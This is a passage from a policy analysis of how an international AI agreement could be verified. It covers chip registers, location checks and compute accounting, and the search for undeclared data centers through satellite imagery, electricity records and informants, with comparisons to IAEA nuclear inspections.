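### Registration, transfers and location checks

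Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten outline, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to forge. A register would list its model, owner and location, and both parties to a sale would report the transfer. If a seller in Taiwan reported shipping 5,000 chips and the buyer reported receiving 4,800, someone would have to explain the other 200. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can similarly ask a state to confirm an import that the exporter has reported.

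Inspectors can then test the register by sampling. Suppose a data center should hold 100,000 chips, but its owner has moved 1,000 of them to a hidden site and put dummies in the racks. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and check their identities, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. Inspecting a declared site can therefore provide evidence of an undeclared one, provided the missing chips were on the register.

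Chips could also help to prove where they are. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign their messages with a built-in secret key that the owner cannot read. A server at a known place could send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. This would show that a chip registered in Singapore had not gone to Beijing, but not which building it was in.

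A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, unplugged or hidden. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit the registered address, but if the chip was gone, they wouldn't know where to look. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device left at the registered address to reply. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably defeat the security features in current chips, and many older chips have none that would help.

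### A chip balance

The accounting formula for nuclear material works for chips too. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 AI chips when an agreement begins. During the next year it imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 20,000 while inspectors watch. The register should then show 1,230,000 chips. If inspectors find 1,215,000, then 15,000 are unaccounted for.

Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they do reactor fuel assemblies, so the count should match the declared number exactly. A gap of 15,000 chips would mean bad paperwork, theft or cheating, and inspectors could ask about each missing serial number.

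Nobody has such a register for the world, but public estimates give a first approximation. Koopmanschap and Barten took theirs from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry:

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Million |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.1 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 |

These units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably operating. The Chinese figure also fits a New York Times estimate, repeated in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at that time.

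Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip model can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of only about 43,000 TPUv7s. Inspectors would need to count physical chips to know whether any are missing, and convert the missing ones to H100-equivalents to know how much computing they could do.

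Epoch has not traced 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a company, but not all of them are suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this compute, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. But knowing which company has the chips does not show where they are, and Epoch had identified the data centers for only 15 percent of the total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company publishes its revenue from AI chips, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. The data also leave out the relatively small number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. A 1 percent error in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates based on sales figures surely have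 a larger error than that.

The total is also out of date. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's work, gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a likely range of 2.7 to 4.1. If that growth continued, the world had about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026, or between 50 and 74 million using the low and high growth rates. At the extrapolated total of 60 million, a 1 percent error would rise to about 600,000.

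### How much the missing chips could do

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. If 100,000 H100-equivalents run for that long at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a certain size. The table shows how many H100-equivalents it would take to reach each limit in 100 days.

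| Limit in operations | Proposals with this limit | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 290 | 0.0014% |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 290,000 | 1.4% |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would exceed the lowest limit about 350 times but reach only a third of the highest. If the 15,000 chips missing from the invented state's balance were H100s, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to break the two stricter limits.

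How accurate inspectors must be depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 10²⁷, accounting for the world's chips to within 1 percent would almost be good enough, because someone who obtained all 200,000 missing H100-equivalents would still have to run them for about 143 days to reach the limit. With a limit of 10²⁴, the accounting would have to be about 700 times more accurate. Inspectors would also have to sample more chips. If only 290 of the 100,000 chips in a data center had been replaced with dummies, a sample of 300 would have a 58 percent chance of including at least one dummy, and inspectors would need to check about 1,000 chips for a 95 percent chance.

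The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train with them would need about half as many chips. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit to cover the same dangers, and the accounting would have to become more accurate every year.

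### Chips made before an agreement

If a register starts on the day an agreement takes effect, inspectors have to rely largely on the state's own declaration for the opening stock. If the state that declared 1,000,000 chips had another 100,000 in a hidden hall, each later yearly balance could still close perfectly, because the hidden chips were never in it. Iraq's domestic uranium concentrate went unnoticed in the same way.

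Sellers' records could help inspectors check the initial declaration. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold and to whom, but the first buyer is often a company that puts them in servers and sells the servers. Inspectors would have to follow the invoices through several firms, some of which may no longer exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might remain unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose because the chips probably belong to many owners. But a single owner with a million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which exceeds every limit in the table.

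If an agreement allowed production to keep growing 3.3-fold a year and inspectors tracked every new chip, one million hidden chips from the old stock would shrink from 5 percent of the world's 20 million to about 0.5 percent in two years. Their owner would fall far behind the leading developers, but could still use the chips to exceed a fixed limit on the size of a training run. If the agreement stopped production instead, the hidden chips would keep their share until they wore out.

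Growth before an agreement has the opposite effect. If the stock of computing power doubles every seven months, half of what exists when the agreement begins will be less than seven months old. Governments that wanted the option of a treaty could start registering new chips now, before agreeing on any limits. At this rate of growth, two years of registration would cover about 90 percent of the stock.

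### Smuggled, scrapped and rented chips

A smuggler can use a trading company to buy chips legally, give a real warehouse as their destination and ship them somewhere else. The manufacturer's records would track the chips only as far as the first sale. A register would make this harder, because the trading company would have to keep accounting for the chips and the location checks would fail once the chips moved.

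Small shipments would be difficult to stop. Under the strictest limit, 290 H100s would be enough for a prohibited training run. Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, so 290 chips fill about 36 servers, which one truck could carry. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that stealing chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls, but they see no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working.

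Owners could also report working chips as scrap. If a state with two million chips says that 3 percent fail each year, it can remove 60,000 from the register each year, and inspectors could not easily tell whether half of them still worked. Inspectors would need to see the chips destroyed or take them away to avoid the kind of doubt that surrounded the missiles Iraq blew up without witnesses.

The register can correctly list the owner and location of rented chips without showing who uses them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing time. Because no chips would be missing, inspectors under an international agreement would have to detect such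 use by checking what declared clusters run.

### Domestic production and government collusion

Tracking works best when the chips cross a border, because the seller's government then has its own record of the sale, which the buyer's government cannot change. If a country makes its own chips, the same government may control the factory, the buyer and the customs office, and can make their records agree.

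China already makes AI chips, notably through Huawei. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thought China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that American restrictions work. Even if he is right, China's chip industry could matter, because a state can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

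American export controls and international chip accounting may therefore conflict. The controls limit how much computing power China can get now, but they encourage it to build factories and memory plants that foreign companies do not supply. If the two countries later agreed on limits, inspectors would have fewer foreign sales records to compare with China's declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. China would have to accept the halt, and the other parties would have to verify it.

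Counting chips is difficult even inside a factory. Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 60 large AI chips and a factory processes 10,000 wafers a year. That makes 600,000 possible chips, but many will have defects. If the factory reports that 50 percent work when 60 percent do, it can leave 60,000 good chips off the register, enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An outsider would have trouble disproving the lower figure, because the share that works is normally a trade secret and changes as engineers improve the process. Inspectors would do better to test the chips alongside the staff and watch the rejects being crushed.

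They could also compare the number of chips with the amount of memory supplied. If each finished chip needs five stacks of fast memory, 60,000 hidden chips need 300,000 stacks that somebody must have made or imported. This check is strong while the memory comes from three foreign companies, but it weakens if the country makes its own, because the government could then falsify both counts.

A government can help a company cheat in simpler ways, by approving false scrap certificates or threatening employees who might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory, because a government should notice them before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report a large hidden cluster would then be a suspect itself, but this rule only helps once somebody has found the cluster.

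Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient to control new chips, since governments could halt production if it failed. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If inspectors could not trust a government's records of its own factories, or if too many chips predated the register, they would have to look for hidden data centers directly.

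## Searching for undeclared AI data centers

An AI data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), so it needs heavy power lines or its own generators. Almost all the electricity it uses becomes heat, so it also needs large cooling machines. Inspectors can look for this equipment from above, search for the site in an electricity company's records, or ask the people who sold the equipment, built the hall or work in it.

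Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how large a data center must be for such searches to find it. They think sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a government is actively hiding a cluster, they think nobody could rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The first estimate rests largely on one experiment with satellite images. The second is mostly judgment, and they call the effects of concealment very uncertain.

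### Cooling equipment seen from above

Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A hall for 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd. Smaller data centers use the same equipment as other businesses:

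| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-meter container | A large share of all commercial buildings |

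The first column will go out of date because newer chips do more computing per watt, while the cooling a site needs depends on its power. If a new chip does twice as much computing as an H100 for the same electricity, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 but look the same from overhead.

The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single study can prove detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies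 may be able to detect smaller sites than the program can.

The paper does not report how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centers, which matters just as much in a search of a whole country. Suppose a country has a million candidate buildings and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would have 1,000 ordinary buildings on their list. A second, independent check that cleared 99 percent of them would leave ten.

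### Two sites that analysts already knew

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reaches a more cautious conclusion than Clymer's. It covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and its author, a trained imagery analyst, warns that even these may be too generic for analysts to find unless they know where to look. The study follows two sites whose locations were public.

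One is a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the start of construction on 15 October 2024, and an image from the day before confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. But in May 2024, before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which would have given an analyst searching the country for data centers no reason to examine it.

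The other site is Colossus, in Memphis, where xAI runs about 200,000 AI chips. Epoch AI counted the cooling machines in satellite images and estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. That range is too wide to check a declared number of chips. Images were more useful for counting gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12.

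Satellites can photograph a country without its consent, though clouds can block the view and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

Infrared images might help find sites whose buildings look ordinary. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. Even an underground cluster has to release its 10 MW of heat somewhere. But an owner can disguise where the heat comes out, and factories also give off heat. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a heat-sensing satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, on 30 March 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, that resolution should be sharp enough to show useful signs of a data center, but the study leaves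 testing this to future research.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, while a cluster that is training a model runs around the clock. An electricity company could pick out customers with a high, flat load, but it would also pick out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

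Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which probably leaves out many in China. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW raises the number to between 1,325 and 30,000, and large hospitals and cold stores have similar loads. A cluster drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary business electricity customers.

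Checking electricity records also requires the searched state's cooperation, because a government that is hiding a cluster can tell its electricity company to falsify them. Wasil and colleagues mention spying on the grid as an alternative. Neither method works if the owner generates power on site, though the generators are visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

Koopmanschap and Barten see images and power records as independent checks, so one may catch a site that the other misses. The checks probably are independent when a data center's owner isn't trying to hide it. But a government that wants to hide one will plan for both checks, so they are likely to fail together.

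### Sales, customs and building records

A data center contains many specialized components besides chips, so a supplier's order book can reveal an undeclared site. Customs data can reveal a surge in imports that the country's declared data centers do not explain. Banks can report unusual payments to chip makers. Wasil and colleagues compare this with Blue Lantern, a US government program that checks buyers of American military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

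Foreign sellers can share their records without the searched state's consent. Records of building permits and domestic sales are harder to get, and a buyer can use shell companies or domestically made chips. Smaller sites also leave fewer records. This is a problem even in the United States, where many permits are public. Epoch AI acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. It added that AI companies sometimes keep their rental contracts secret, so researchers may know a lot about a building but not who uses it.

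### Employees and spies

An informant can reveal a cluster of any size, wherever it is. Baker and colleagues counted the people companies credited with building well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

If each of 300 people independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. With 30 people, it is 26 percent. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them, so the true chance per person could be well below 1 percent. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

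One proposal is to give inspectors regular private meetings with employees, so that an informant does not have to seek anyone out. Employees could also see some of what their employer has declared, which would help them notice a lie. Inspectors could interview people separately and compare their answers. Governments could also offer rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. But money may matter less to someone who expects to be tried for treason, and a state with a hidden cluster is unlikely to bring the cluster's staff to the meetings.

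Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centers without the state's permission. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without strong agencies could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong incentive to do it well. Intercepting communications is less promising, because a training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the cluster. Sensors that detect vibration or noise could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for finding one.

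### Inspections on suspicion

An inspector who gets inside will usually recognize a hall full of AI servers without laboratory tests. Finding the right building is harder. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement, along with satellite images and suppliers' records.

Suppose 1,000 buildings look suspicious, one of them holds an undeclared AI cluster, and the agreement allows 20 inspections a year. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 2 percent chance of finding it in a year. If other evidence cuts the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 percent.

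States would also have to agree on the number of inspections. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Washington wanted seven annual inspections of suspicious tremors and Moscow offered three. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from seismologists. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind for which inspections were needed.

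### The nuclear tools, one by one

An AI agreement could copy most of the tools the IAEA uses to look for undeclared nuclear activity, but some would be much less effective.

| Nuclear tool | Possible AI version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Description of every building on a nuclear site | The same for every declared data center | About as useful |
| Export reports | Reports on AI chips and perhaps on large cooling and power equipment | Better for new foreign chips, worse for old or domestic ones |
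| Complementary access | Short-notice visits to any building that raises a question | Quicker to interpret, but the evidence is easier to move |
| Environmental sampling | None known | Missing |
| State evaluation | A comparison of a country's chips, power use, construction and staff | The same method, without the experience |
| Intelligence from other governments | The same | Just as selective |

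Site-wide declarations would address the risk of a secret cluster in or next to a known data center, the AI version of Tuwaitha. Baker and colleagues would add another IAEA practice, checking a building against its plans during construction so that the owner cannot include a hidden room. Neither measure would help inspectors find a site the government has never mentioned.

Export reports should work well for AI chips because so few suppliers make them. The reports would work less well for cooling equipment, since hospitals and hotels buy it too. The list of equipment to report would also need frequent revision. The IAEA's Board went 25 years without updating the Additional Protocol's list, and chip designs would change many times in that period.

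Complementary access usually comes with 24 hours' notice, which might give the owner of an undeclared data center time to remove the servers. The servers for 10,000 H100s would fill about 35 trucks, and the Iraqi convoy that inspectors caught up with near Fallujah in 1991 had about 100. The owner could not easily remove the transformers and cooling towers overnight, so inspectors would find an empty hall with a 10 MW power supply. The first team at Tarmiya found something similar, with the electrical equipment still in place but the magnets gone.

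Inspectors in Iraq could still collect dust, and the uranium in it disproved the government's account. Computing leaves no known trace of this kind, and an owner can erase the records and carry the trained model away on a hard drive. Inspectors could learn that a hall had once held a large cluster, but probably not whether the cluster had been used to break the agreement.

An evaluation of the whole state could start, as the IAEA's does for nuclear material, by listing the ways a government might get a secret cluster. It might hide chips it already has, smuggle chips in, make its own or misuse a declared site. Signs of a secret cluster could include imports that can't be matched to any known data center, or well-known researchers who have left their jobs and stopped publishing.

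A large AI cluster is much easier to find by its power use than a centrifuge plant. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, a high estimate, the plant would draw an average of about 60 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of what 10,000 H100s use. Satellites can also cover a whole country without its consent, while the IAEA's Board has never approved sampling whole regions for uranium.

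### How quickly inspectors would have to find it

The large enrichment programs in Iraq, Iran and Libya stayed hidden for 8 to 17 years, but most were discovered before they had produced enough material for a bomb. There may be much less time to detect a violation of an AI agreement. At the training speeds assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, in about three days. It would take almost eight years to reach the loosest, 10²⁷, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s would get there in less than ten months.

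*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents an economic model in which two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable, and the one that is behind secretly breaks the agreement. If it cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, it needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year of compliance, and 5.7 after two years. If the leader needs ten months to detect the cheating and respond, it would be in time at the beginning but too late a year later, unless the pause was about to end anyway. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but an inspection system that is fast enough when an agreement is signed may become too slow even if nobody changes it.

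### Lower limits and scattered clusters

Optimists emphasize how much hardware advanced AI needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, argues that large computing facilities are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they require so much space and equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The scheme it outlines, which consists of special hardware in data centers and a shared facility for confidential checks, would help with declared sites, but countries would still need another way to find undeclared ones.

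Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about verification but not about searching for secret data centers. They would put more effort into tracking chips, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could then replace one large cluster. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 5 MW, which falls in the gap in Clymer's sample.

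Splitting a hidden cluster can also make it more likely that inspectors find part of it. If a government divides 100,000 chips evenly among 20 sites, and each site has an independent 10 percent chance of being discovered in a year, inspectors have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. They would then have proof of a violation, but up to 95,000 chips could still be running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues think informants and records of who has held each chip could still work when clusters are scattered, but inspections and images would be less effective.

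Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt dangerous AI development. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers. No satellite or electricity company could find a cluster that small. The proposal therefore depends on gathering chips into monitored buildings, and the search for undeclared sites would mostly be a search for chips that owners had failed to hand over.

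Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to look only for hidden clusters built from chips that existed when the agreement began. But the two authors expect this search to become impossible sooner than the other parts of verification. As algorithms improve, the limit on training runs would fall to keep up, and clusters of better chips would fit into smaller buildings, so the limit would eventually apply to clusters too small to find.

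Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of AI capability forever. They would use verification to keep watch on the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defenses before others can build the same thing. Slowing chip production would give governments more time, at a high cost. On that view, inspectors have to find the largest clusters quickly, but not every cluster of 1,000 chips. The largest clusters also use the most power and employ the most people.
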